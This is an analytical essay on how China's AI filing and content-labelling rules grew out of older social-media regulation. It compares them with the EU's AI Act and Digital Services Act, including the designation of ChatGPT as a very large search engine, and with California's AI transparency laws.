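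In November 2018 the CAC applied the test to online services in general. The definition, as translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), covers a list of services, including forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and mini-apps, and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can "incite the public to engage in specific activities". The China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media, thought the government wanted to prepare for shocks from new technologies instead of reacting to them.

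Providers carried out the 2018 assessment themselves and sent a report to the CAC and the police before launch. They had to check whether they had enough security staff, verified users' identities, kept logs, screened account names and reposts, handled complaints and could help the authorities with investigations. Nearly all of these checks assume a service where users post things for others to read. A company could answer every point without explaining what its algorithm could do.

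Each later rule attached new duties to the same phrase:

| Rules | Articles with the trigger | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online services, 2018 | 2 | Self-assessment, with a report before launch |
| Recommendation algorithms, 2021 | 23, 24, 27 | Grading by risk, algorithm filing, security assessment |
| Deep synthesis, 2022 | 19, 20 | Algorithm filing, security assessment of new products and functions |
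| Generative AI, 2023 | 17 | Security assessment, algorithm filing |

Only the 2018 rules define the phrase, so whether a chatbot meets the trigger depends on a definition made for social media. The first part of the definition fits chatbots poorly, because conversations with them are private and what a user types does not reach other users. The second part fits better, since a chatbot that talks to millions of people could presumably urge them all to do something. In practice, officials seem to have avoided this question. The lawyers ChinaTalk interviewed understood the trigger to cover generative AI open to the public, including typical chatbots and image generators.

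Using the old phrase in 2023 was also a concession to companies. The April draft of the generative AI measures would have required a security assessment before any generative AI product reached the public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) point out in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that the final text limits this duty to services that meet the trigger, in line with the existing rules. If officials treat every public product as meeting the trigger, the concession is much smaller than it looked.

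Article 23 of the recommendation rules also sets criteria for grading algorithms. In the translation by Toner and colleagues, it lists public-opinion properties or social mobilization capability, content categories, the number of users, the importance of the data and the degree of interference in users' activities. The named criteria do not include how capable the algorithm is. Leaving this out was reasonable for news feeds, whose effects depend mostly on how many people read them, but a model that can find flaws in software may be dangerous even with ten users.

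### Algorithm, service or model

The trigger determines who must file, but Chinese rules have changed what a filing describes. Sheehan observed that the CAC required disclosure for each algorithm, apparently because it believed regulators have to understand individual algorithms and perhaps intervene in them. As a result, some companies had to make more than five filings for one app. This was reasonable for a video app, where ranking, search and content filtering can be separate pieces of software that engineers can describe and alter one at a time. A large language model can do all three jobs with a single set of weights, the numbers that training produces, so officials would learn very little from a separate filing for each function.

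Under the deep synthesis rules, filings also depend on a company's role, which is why Baidu has two for ERNIE. One app can need five filings and one model can need two, so the number of entries in the registry doesn't show how many models exist or how widely companies use them.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) made the service the unit of regulation. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines generative AI technology as "models and relevant technologies", but the duties fall on the service provider. Article 17 directs that provider to the algorithm filing process, in which officials check the algorithm by questioning a model.

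The Cyberspace Administration of China still counts services in its public notices. In September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services had already completed the model filing, it recorded a change in the filed information of only one, though developers update their models much more often than that. Perhaps most updates do not count as changes, or companies file major new versions as new services. If most updates do not count, many users are talking to a version that officials never tested. ChinaTalk's interviews suggest that officials stay in contact with companies after launch, so they may catch some of the differences between the tested and current versions.

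However, making a service available on new types of device can require a filing. According to a November 2026 headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed a filing to add tablets and laptops. This makes sense if the regulator is concerned with a service's public reach, but it would be an odd priority if the main concern were the model's abilities, which need not change when a user moves from a phone to a laptop.

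### Why the deep synthesis rules were not enough

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, and by April the CAC was already consulting on their successor. The definition in the 2022 provisions was already broad enough to include chatbots, since Article 23 lists "question-and-answer dialogues" among the technologies covered. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on "smart dialogue" services that simulate people and might mislead the public.

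Rules that began with face swaps also covered text, perhaps partly because of corporate lobbying. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report that rejected the word "deepfake" as unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. To show how useful the technology could be, the report described many kinds of generated content besides face swaps. Regulators adopted the softer term and a broad definition that included text. Sheehan thinks the report may have helped broaden the regulation, though he says regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway. Either way, a definition can cover chatbots even if regulators gave them little thought.

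The duties in the deep synthesis rules did not fit generative AI. Besides the weakness of labels for text and the gap for offline services, Sheehan mentions the increasingly general-purpose nature of the technology. The generative AI measures also reach further into a model's development. The deep synthesis rules told companies to keep training data secure and to follow the law on personal information. The generative AI measures also cover the sources of the data and of any underlying model, intellectual property, the accuracy and diversity of the data, and the instructions given to data labelers. When a provider finds illegal output, it has to correct the model, for example through further training.

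The change probably reflects a difference in risk. The main danger with a face-swap app is a user who picks somebody else's face, but a chatbot can give a forbidden or false answer to an innocent question because of what it learned in training. A regulator who cares about the answer therefore has to care about the training too.

Sheehan infers from the contact details on the drafts that the CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the first two sets of rules and its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the third, on generative AI. The new drafters changed a great deal but kept the filing requirement. That is weak evidence for path dependence, since the registry seems to have become the agency's habit and not just one bureau's. The draft is also weak evidence against the misfit argument, because the CAC proposed duties better suited to chatbots only four and a half months after ChatGPT's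 release.

### Five cases

The table shows how the rules appear to apply to particular products, based on the legal texts and accounts of practice.

| Case | Deep synthesis rules | Generative AI measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public chatbot | Algorithm filing, assessment, labels, identity checks | Algorithm filing and assessment; in practice model filing, or app registration if it calls a filed model |
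| Model sold to businesses | Filing as a technical supporter | Unclear, unless a customer offers it to the public |
| Model used only inside its developer | None | None |
| Open weights | Possibly filing as a technical supporter | Nothing clear for publishing the weights; the usual duties for anyone who runs a public service on them |
| Agent acting on other websites | As for a chatbot, if it generates content | As for a chatbot; few duties about its actions |

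The filing rules clearly cover public chatbots, but these services also show how older rules can limit the effect of relaxing newer ones. The April 2023 draft required providers to verify users' real identities, and the CAC dropped this requirement from the final measures. Duan and colleagues suggest that many services provided through an API could not have complied. But Article 9 of the deep synthesis rules still requires identity verification, so a chatbot that counts as a deep synthesis service must verify its users even though the newer measures don't require it.

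The generative AI measures are less clear about models sold only to businesses. Suppose a developer sells a bank access to its model, and only the bank's staff use it. The measures do not cover the bank, because Article 2 excludes enterprises that use the technology without offering it to the public. They may cover the developer, because Article 22 counts supply through an API as providing a service, but the bank may not count as "the public". People in the industry told ChinaTalk that officials read the scope broadly and may include some business-only products. The older deep synthesis rules are clearer, since they have no exclusion for business use and require technical supporters to file, as Baidu did.

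If the bank then puts the model into a customer-service assistant on its website, the assistant is open to the public. The bank can use the lighter app registration procedure only if the model has already been filed. A developer that wants such customers therefore has a commercial reason to file, whether or not the law requires it. This probably leads developers to file many models sold to businesses that the rules do not clearly cover.

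A developer that uses a model only internally does not have to file it. Article 2 excludes industry associations, enterprises, research institutions and others that "research, develop, and use" generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This exclusion covers use as well as research, though it is often called a research exclusion. It has no limit on a model's size or abilities, and it applies even when a company uses the model to make money. The deep synthesis rules do not mention research, but they apply only to companies that provide or support an internet information service, so they do not cover a purely internal model either.

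The exclusion also covers a model that a Chinese company offers only to people abroad. ChinaTalk suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while waiting for a filing at home. Export controls on models are a separate branch of law.

Open weights are the most awkward case because the measures do not mention them. A developer that publishes a model's weights does not generate content for the public, but someone who downloads them and runs a chatbot for users in mainland China does, and has to file. The developer could count as a technical supporter of every such service, since the deep synthesis rules define that role broadly. Article 15 of those rules also requires a security assessment from companies that supply tools for generating faces or voices, or other content that might involve national security. This covers a downloadable voice-cloning model. Whether it covers a model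 that writes text or code depends on how broadly officials interpret "national security".

Even if an open-weight developer filed, the remedies would not work well. Under Article 14 of the generative AI measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and correct the model. The developer can do this to its own copy but not to the copies that others have downloaded. Much of the system assumes that whoever answers to the regulator still controls the model, which is no longer true once the weights are published.

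The filing rules cover AI agents as products better than they cover what agents do. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as booking a ticket or filling in a form on someone else's site. A company that offers one to the Chinese public provides a generative AI service, so it has to file or register like the maker of a chatbot. The provider is then responsible as a "producer" of online content. This works if the agent posts an insult on a forum, but less well if it cancels the wrong order, because a cancelled order is not content in any ordinary sense. The measures do not require a log of the agent's actions, a way to stop it halfway, or permission from the website it visits.

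The recommendation rules, the oldest of the three, forbid providers to use algorithms to register false accounts or post fake likes and comments (Article 14), or to obstruct the normal operation of other companies' online services (Article 15). The CAC aimed these provisions at platforms that manipulate their rankings or hinder competitors. But the rules also cover "generative or synthetic" algorithms that provide information to users, so a lawyer could argue that they apply to an AI agent that floods a shop's website or leaves fake reviews. It is unclear whether any official has tried to apply them this way.

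Chinese authorities have dealt with agents mostly outside the filing rules. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which the provider of software-based generative AI is liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. This liability gives companies a reason to be careful with agents, but it applies only after harm has occurred and someone has sued.

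In November 2026, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a voluntary convention on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Its eight measures include ways to verify agents, better defences against attack and common standards that let different companies' agents work together. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, led the effort. The same institute led the committee that drafted a voluntary pledge on recommendation algorithms in 2019, at the CAC's request, about two years before the CAC published its draft rules. If the pattern holds, binding rules on agents may follow, though a single precedent is weak evidence.

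### The reply to the misfit argument

A defender of the Chinese approach would say that these gaps are temporary, because the CAC keeps closing them. When companies began building on each other's algorithms, the CAC added the technical supporter category. When hundreds of apps began to call the same few models, it added app registration. The generative AI measures closed the offline gap in the deep synthesis rules by covering services to the public whether or not they run over the internet. The CAC now lists generative AI on phones separately in its notices. It accepted seven such services in July and August 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), in addition to the three phone services and the human-like one from the autumn.

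These changes are good evidence against the claim that categories are hard to change. The CAC made several of them through administrative practice, without reopening the old rules, and none required anyone to admit that the algorithm had been the wrong unit. App registration even moved the system some way towards treating the model as its unit, because an app's route depends on whether someone has filed the underlying model, and the app has to display the model's name.

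*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, extends oversight to agents and open-source models. Earlier editions were guidance, not law, so the new one probably does not create a filing duty, but it may show what the next changes to the rules will cover.

The patches extend the rules to more kinds of product, supplier and device, but in nearly every case the duty still starts when somebody prepares to offer something to the public in mainland China. They do not address dangers a model poses before then.

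### Risks before release

A capability risk is a danger that comes from what a model can do, whoever uses it. A model that is very good at breaking into computer systems is a risk from the day it finishes training, or earlier. An employee could misuse it, a thief could copy the weights, or the model could do damage while its developer tests it on the company's network. Under the Chinese filing rules, a developer could train such a model and use it in-house for a year without telling the CAC about it.

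The model filing lets officials examine a model before its public release, unlike a filing made ten days after launch. But the process starts only when the company has decided to launch, and by then the company may have used the model for months. Inspection powers have a similar limit. Under Article 19 of the generative AI measures, officials can require providers to explain their training data and algorithms. A company with a public chatbot is a provider and has to answer questions about that chatbot, but it is doubtful whether this duty extends to a stronger model it has not released.

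According to the misfit argument, this gap comes from the trigger. A regulator that starts from public opinion has no interest in a model the public cannot use, so an exclusion for internal work looks natural and needs no defense. This fits Capoccia's point about familiar categories. Yet the drafting history suggests that the CAC chose the exclusion deliberately. Duan and colleagues report that it was not in the April 2023 draft and that regulators added it in response to public comments, to lighten the burden on companies developing models. An agency that could not see beyond its old category would not have needed an explicit exclusion. The final measures also gained articles promoting AI innovation and shared computing resources.

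The EU's AI Act supports this reading, because it also exempts research and development before release but has nothing like the public-opinion trigger. Governments that want an AI industry tend to leave laboratories alone, whatever rules they had before. The old Chinese category probably made the exclusion easier to write and harder to notice, but industrial policy seems to have been the main reason for it.

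The trigger may matter more for which agency could close the gap. The CAC's authority comes from its control of online content, and Sheehan doubted in 2023 that it could keep its lead once regulation moved on to areas such as frontier AI research. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which deals with research and development, drafted the document on ethics in science and technology that the party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in March 2022. That document names AI as one of three areas of particular concern. It covers the internal checks that scientists and developers should have, which makes it much more relevant to unreleased models than the filing rules are. But the ministry did not sign the recommendation or deep synthesis rules, and it has no registry for models. A duty to report dangerous capabilities before release would therefore need either a CAC with authority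 over laboratories or a science ministry with something like the CAC's filing system.

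## How deepfake labels became labels for all AI-generated content

China's labelling rules apply to what an AI service produces, even after the content leaves the service, while its filing rules apply to the company that offers the service. The labelling duty has widened a great deal since 2019, when Chinese regulators wanted labels on fake videos. Since September 2025, one set of labelling rules has covered AI-generated songs, pictures and essays, and social networks have had to check for hidden labels.

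| Issued | Chinese rules | What needs a label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | Online audiovisual services | Fake video and audio made with deep learning |
| December 2021 | Recommendation algorithms | Unlabelled synthetic content that a platform finds |
| November 2022 | Deep synthesis | Everything the service generates, with a conspicuous label where the public might be misled |
| July 2023 | Generative AI | Images, videos and other output, as in the deep synthesis rules |
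| March 2025 | Labelling measures | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, with duties for platforms too |
| April 2026 | Human-like AI services | The fact that the user is talking to an AI |

The 2019 rule was a response to Zao, a face-swapping app that became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store within days of its launch that August. Sheehan thinks the CAC and its partner agencies probably wrote the rule in a hurry, and it was vague about which applications it covered and how to label them.

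The deep synthesis rules of 2022 were more precise. Article 16 requires providers to mark everything their users generate or edit, in a way that does not interfere with its use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label for services that might confuse or mislead the public, such as face swapping, voice imitation, realistic virtual scenes, and chat or writing tools that simulate a person. For other services, providers only have to offer users a labelling function and tell them about it. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove the labels.

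### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

Chat and writing tools probably ended up on a list that began with face swaps partly because Tencent's 2020 report replaced "deepfake" with "deep synthesis". According to Sheehan, the new phrase had never appeared in Chinese state media before then. Tencent's researchers also warned governments not to rush into regulation and argued that the technology would not "erode truth in society". In December 2020 the party's Central Committee still asked for rules on "deepfakes", but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term throughout, and the older word appeared only in an accompanying article.

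The choice of word mattered in 2025, when the CAC wrote detailed labelling rules. The 2022 definition already included text, so the new rules could simply cite Article 17. If the earlier rule had covered only deepfakes, regulators would have had to justify extending it from faces and voices to essays. Tencent's own chatbot, Yuanbao, now has to comply with the broader labelling duty.

Tencent's term saved the regulators some work but probably did not determine whether text would need a label. The CAC had quickly written a new definition of generative AI in 2023, so it could presumably have written one for labels as well.

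A rumour in March 2025 showed why regulators wanted the labelling rules to cover text. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes how a man named Xu used an app's AI writing feature to produce a story about a celebrity losing a fortune gambling abroad. The story used no one's face or voice, but readers began guessing who the celebrity was, and a singer's management company had to deny that it was him. The police published their findings on 14 March, the day the CAC released its labelling measures.

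### The 2025 measures

The labelling measures, translated as *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025), have only 14 articles. Four agencies signed them, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. The law firm blog post *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (Inside Privacy, 2025) describes them as implementing labelling duties already in the three earlier regulations, which is mostly right. Article 4, on visible labels, applies where Article 17 of the deep synthesis rules does, and Article 5, on hidden labels, refers to Article 16 of those rules.

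A mandatory national standard, 国家标准化管理委员会's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), from China's standards administration, fixes the form of the visible labels:

| Content | Visible label |
| --- | --- |
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a small "AI" mark, at the start, at the end or in the middle |
| Image | Words along an edge or in a corner, at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
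| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" |
| Video | Words at an edge or corner of the opening frames, in the same minimum size, for at least two seconds |

The hidden label is a short string in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored in the file. It sits in a field called "AIGC" and records whether the content is AI-generated, which company made it, and a unique number for the item. When someone posts the file, the platform adds its name and its own number for the item to the string. A digital watermark, which alters the picture or sound itself, is optional.

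Article 6 then tells platforms what to do with a file that a user uploads:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is.
2. If the metadata contains no label but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be.
3. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

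The platform records the result of its check in the file as a 1, 2 or 3. If someone makes a picture with a chatbot and posts the original file on a social network, the network reads the metadata and labels the picture as definitely AI-generated. If she posts a screenshot, the metadata is gone, and the label depends on whether she declares the picture or the network's software detects it. Making platforms check and label content is the largest change from 2022, when the duties fell mainly on the company that generated it. There was a precedent in Article 9 of the recommendation rules, which required platforms to label any unlabelled synthetic content they found before passing it on.

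Users such as advertising agencies may ask for a copy without a visible label. Article 9 of the measures allows this if the provider makes the user responsible for labelling and keeps a log for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata should stay in the file, and a platform that reads it would add a visible label again.

App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labelling materials. Companies must also submit these materials when they file their algorithms, which ties the labels to the registry. The measures leave penalties to existing laws.

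### Enforcement in 2026

The CAC began by enforcing the measures against apps. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025) records a first round of enforcement in November 2025, less than three months after the measures took effect.

The best-known enforcement case, in April 2026, involved ByteDance, which owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that inspectors found labelling failures in the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina). Local officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. The CAC did not announce a fine.

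A smaller company in Sichuan fared worse, in a case the CAC published in September. Its mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, offered AI chat and image generation. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) reports that the app had no visible labels, no metadata and no labels on exported files. Officials ordered it offline. The company had also skipped the security assessment that the public-opinion trigger requires, so it is not clear that the labeling failures alone would have led to the same result.

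Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that, in one phase of a campaign, officials removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC's notice, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), sorts the published cases into seven types, including vulgar remakes of classic novels, invented disasters, impersonation and harm to children. Missing labels are not among them. A label would not have made most of this content acceptable, so the 5.61 million removals show little about labelling.

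Two other figures relate more directly to labeling. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a news agency page, links to a report that a campaign against false information without AI labels dealt with 13,421 accounts. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an incident monitor entry, gives a figure about seven times as high, but an AI system wrote the entry's summary, which may combine several campaigns.

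The most detailed enforcement figures come from a campaign that also covered videos not made with AI. From May 2026, the CAC made platforms label short videos under six headings, one of which is "AI-generated". By 10 July, the platforms had removed 241,000 videos, acted against 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, according to *短视频内容标注不规范？中央网信办从严处置*, an article in *Science and Technology Daily* (Cui, 2026). They corrected or added about five labels for every video they removed, which suggests that they treated most failures as mistakes.

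The accounts that the CAC named in July had posted staged videos, with no mention of AI. The videos showed scenes such as a single father delivering food with his child, and were not labelled as fiction. The labelling duty has therefore widened again, to cover deception that doesn't require AI. This fits a regulator mainly concerned with what the public believes.

### The European Union and California

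The European Union widened its labelling rules while drafting the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft required chatbots to tell people that they were dealing with an AI, and anyone who published a deepfake to disclose that it was artificial. The final law, adopted in 2024, kept both duties in Article 50 and added two more. Companies whose AI systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, and publishers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The Digital Services Act of 2022 had already listed prominent marking of deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms may have to take.

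These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), and more than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Although the code is voluntary, the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

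The EU rules also contain an exception that the Chinese measures lack. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice' to help label content* (2026), the disclosure duty depends on whether the content has had human review or editorial control. Under Article 50, this exception is for text, so a newspaper can publish an AI-written article on politics without a label if an editor has checked it and someone takes responsibility for it.

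California had two earlier rules to build on. Its 2018 bot law bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Its 2019 election deepfake law restricted deceptive recordings of candidates shortly before an election. Disclosure was a defence under both laws, so a campaign could publish a manipulated video if it said the video was manipulated.

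The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 made disclosure a duty of the company that builds the generator. It is separate from the 2025 act on developers of frontier AI. The 2024 act covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free tool that detects their own output, give users the option of a visible label, and put a hidden label in every image, video and sound recording the system generates. These duties do not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules. It also added duties for large platforms and websites that host downloadable models from January 2027, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. The bot law stayed in force alongside the act, a clear example of layering.

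| | China | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible label | Where the public might be misled | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | Optional for the user |
| Hidden mark | Metadata; watermark optional | Machine-readable mark | In images, video and audio |
| Text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Platforms must detect marks | Yes | Not under Article 50 | From January 2027 |
| In force | September 2025 | August 2026 | August 2026 |

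The three systems are more alike than their histories are. All of them shifted their focus from the person who publishes a fake towards the company whose software made it, and from labels that people see towards labels that software reads. Shared technology explains this at least as well as path dependence does, because once anybody can generate a thousand pictures an hour, regulators who want labels have little choice but to automate them.

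### How often the labels are there

Enforcement totals do not show what share of AI content carries a correct label. The CAC did not publish the number of uploads, so the 1.275 million repairs to Chinese short videos could be a large or tiny fraction of the videos that needed labels. A better method is to post AI-generated content and count how much of it ends up correctly labeled.

Two Western studies in 2025 found gaps in the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. *Missing the Mark*, by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms that had promised to label such content, and the platforms labelled about 30% of them.

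Both studies predate the EU and Californian duties, so they measure what companies did when labelling was largely voluntary. Repeating them in 2027 would show whether the law has helped. Their results may also explain why China put duties on platforms as well as generators. If only 38% of generators marked their output, most synthetic images would go unlabelled even if platforms recognised every mark. The Chinese system tries to catch the rest with user declarations and detection software, but the official figures do not measure how well that works. Running the same experiment on Douyin or Weibo would be more informative than another campaign total.

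Publishers also have a reason to avoid labels. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Users who honestly label their content can therefore lose some of the audience they would keep by stripping the metadata.

### Text, mixed work and agents

A label works well when the audience's likely mistake is about whether something happened. Someone who hears a cloned voice asking for money, or sees a video of a flood that never took place, mainly needs to know that it is synthetic.

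Text is harder to label because metadata belongs to a file and disappears when somebody copies a paragraph into a message, and anyone can delete the words "AI-generated" from the end of an essay. The European answer is a watermark in the wording. Uuk describes the version that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, announced in August 2026. It slightly influences the model's choice of words, so that a detector can later estimate the likelihood that Claude helped to write the text. Readers do not notice the watermark, and it cannot identify the user.

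Watermarking needs a long enough text to work. Kalina Bontcheva, a co-chair of the group that drafted the EU code, says that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many rumours are shorter. Xu's story might have been long enough to carry a watermark, but the headline people repeated was too short.

A deeper problem with labelling text is that readers can infer little about its truth from its origin. A chatbot's summary of a court ruling may be more accurate than a person's. Readers who learn to distrust labelled text may also trust unlabelled text too much.

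Labels also fit mixed human and AI work poorly. The Chinese metadata uses 1, 2 and 3 for content that is, may be or is suspected of being AI-generated. These codes show degrees of certainty, and the metadata doesn't record how much of the work the AI did. A photo from which AI removed a lamppost could get the same code as a hoax about a riot that never happened. The EU's exception for edited text is more sensible because it depends on who takes responsibility, but outsiders can hardly tell a careful review from a quick glance.

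Agents fall only partly under these rules. Uuk reports that, according to the Commission's help desk for the AI Act, the transparency duties apply where an agent is meant to interact with people or generate content. An agent that phones a restaurant should therefore say that it is an AI, but one that deletes the wrong files on a company server has produced nothing to label. China has faced a related problem with software that automatically runs social media accounts and posts comments as if a person had written them. The CAC punished accounts that promoted such tools, but it treated the offence as fake online activity rather than a failure to label.

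### What labels leave out

These labels don't show regulators what a model can do. A poem gets the same kind of label whether it comes from a small model on a phone or from one that can hack into a bank's computer systems. The Chinese metadata includes the provider's name and a number for the item, but not the model's name. California's hidden label is more informative because it includes the system's name and version, but it doesn't include test results.

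Labels also do little against many of the worst risks, because they protect people who don't know that AI made something. A criminal who asks a model for help with malware knows where the answer came from, and the victims never see a label. A developer that uses a powerful model only internally may publish no output at all. The legal scholar Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, calls labelling a cornerstone of China's approach to "AI content governance", a claim limited to content.

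This supports the misfit argument only in part. Labels would be a poor substitute for testing a model's capabilities, but governments can require both. The main drawback is that labels take up officials' attention. Since 2025, companies have had to include labelling materials in their algorithm filings, which gives officials one more thing to check that is unrelated to dangerous capabilities. How much time this takes is unknown.

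The capacity argument is stronger here than the slight usefulness of any single label suggests. The committee that drafted the 2019 pledge on recommendation algorithms also worked on deepfakes. Sheehan writes that from January 2020 it collected tools for making and detecting them, began drafting ways to evaluate detectors and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video. By September 2026 the largest Chinese platforms had databases of faces, voiceprints and known violations, and Xinhua reports that they were still expanding them. Chinese generators and platforms also have a common format for recording where a file came from. A country that started in 2025 would have needed time to build all this.

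Some of the labelling system could help with frontier AI. If one company's model caused harm through content posted on another company's service, the provider's name and item number in the metadata would help investigators find the source, and the logs might lead them to the user. The standard also reserves a field for a digital signature, which makes a forged label easier to spot. But the signature is optional, and the people investigators most need to trace are the most likely to have removed the metadata. A team skilled at recognising synthetic media would also still have to learn how to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

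## How the EU's recommender-system rules extend to chatbots

The European Union also regulated recommendation algorithms before chatbots, but it did not build a registry. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the companies behind the largest online services to assess their own risks every year and pay an auditor to check their compliance, while the European Commission supervises. The Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT was now one of those services (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and has not yet had to publish a risk assessment, so the evidence on how well these requirements suit a chatbot comes from the rules themselves and their use on other services.

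### Duties at 45 million users

The heavier duties begin when a platform or search engine reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission had designated 28 such services by the end of August. These are the main duties that concern algorithms:

- Disclosure of parameters (Article 27): the company explains in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in its recommendations and how users can change them.
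- An option without profiling (Article 38): users can choose at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on a profile of them.
- Risk assessment (Article 34): once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks, the company examines the systemic risks of its service.
- Mitigation (Article 35): the company takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found.
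- Audit (Article 37): an independent firm checks the company's compliance every year.
- Data access (Article 40): vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can collect what is publicly accessible on the service.

The EU requires companies to assess the risks of their chatbots, and officials judge whether they did so properly, whereas in China officials question a chatbot themselves before the public can use it. A company can therefore break EU law by analysing a risk badly, even if nobody proves that the risk led to harm. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

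The Commission's algorithm specialists work at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in April 2023 as part of the Commission's in-house research service. They help enforcement staff interpret risk reports and examine how recommender systems behave. The Act also allows the Commission to demand an explanation of an algorithm's design, logic and testing, a power that would be of little use without people who could understand the answer. These specialists are the most promising regulatory capacity the EU has gained from its platform rules, although it is hard to tell from outside how much they contribute to any particular case.

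### ChatGPT as a search engine

Under the Act, a search engine is a service that lets users search more or less the whole web, and its results may come "in any format". When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it answered only from what its model had learned in training, but OpenAI added web search in October 2024. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that this feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives about 159 million for the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the Act's threshold for designation.

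Lawmakers had not foreseen ChatGPT when they wrote the Digital Services Act, but the London law professor Martin Husovec thought the Act's wording covered it, according to Inside Telecom's *Europe’s Digital Dilemma and the Long Road to Regulating ChatGPT*. The AI Act of 2024 had made that reading easier. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) mentions chatbots that search the web and combine the results into a single answer as a way of providing a search engine.

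The Commission therefore gave an old category a new use without changing its text, which is conversion. The grid predicted layering for the EU, but conversion was possible because neither the Parliament nor the Council votes on a designation, and the phrase "in any format" is broad enough to allow this reading. In Beijing, too, conversion happened at the stage that one agency controlled alone.

OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT had passed the Digital Services Act's threshold for designation, and a Commission source expected a decision in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The Commission did not designate ChatGPT until the end of August 2026. The act's heaviest duties will therefore reach ChatGPT in January 2027, 17 months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.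 This delay counts against the claim that earlier rules bring oversight sooner, although ChatGPT was already subject to the Digital Services Act's lighter duties for ordinary search engines.

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, regulates search engines but does not list generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think ChatGPT's designation as a search engine makes it more plausible that the Commission will eventually apply that law to OpenAI too. If it does, the search-engine label will become harder to reverse, because a second set of duties will depend on it.

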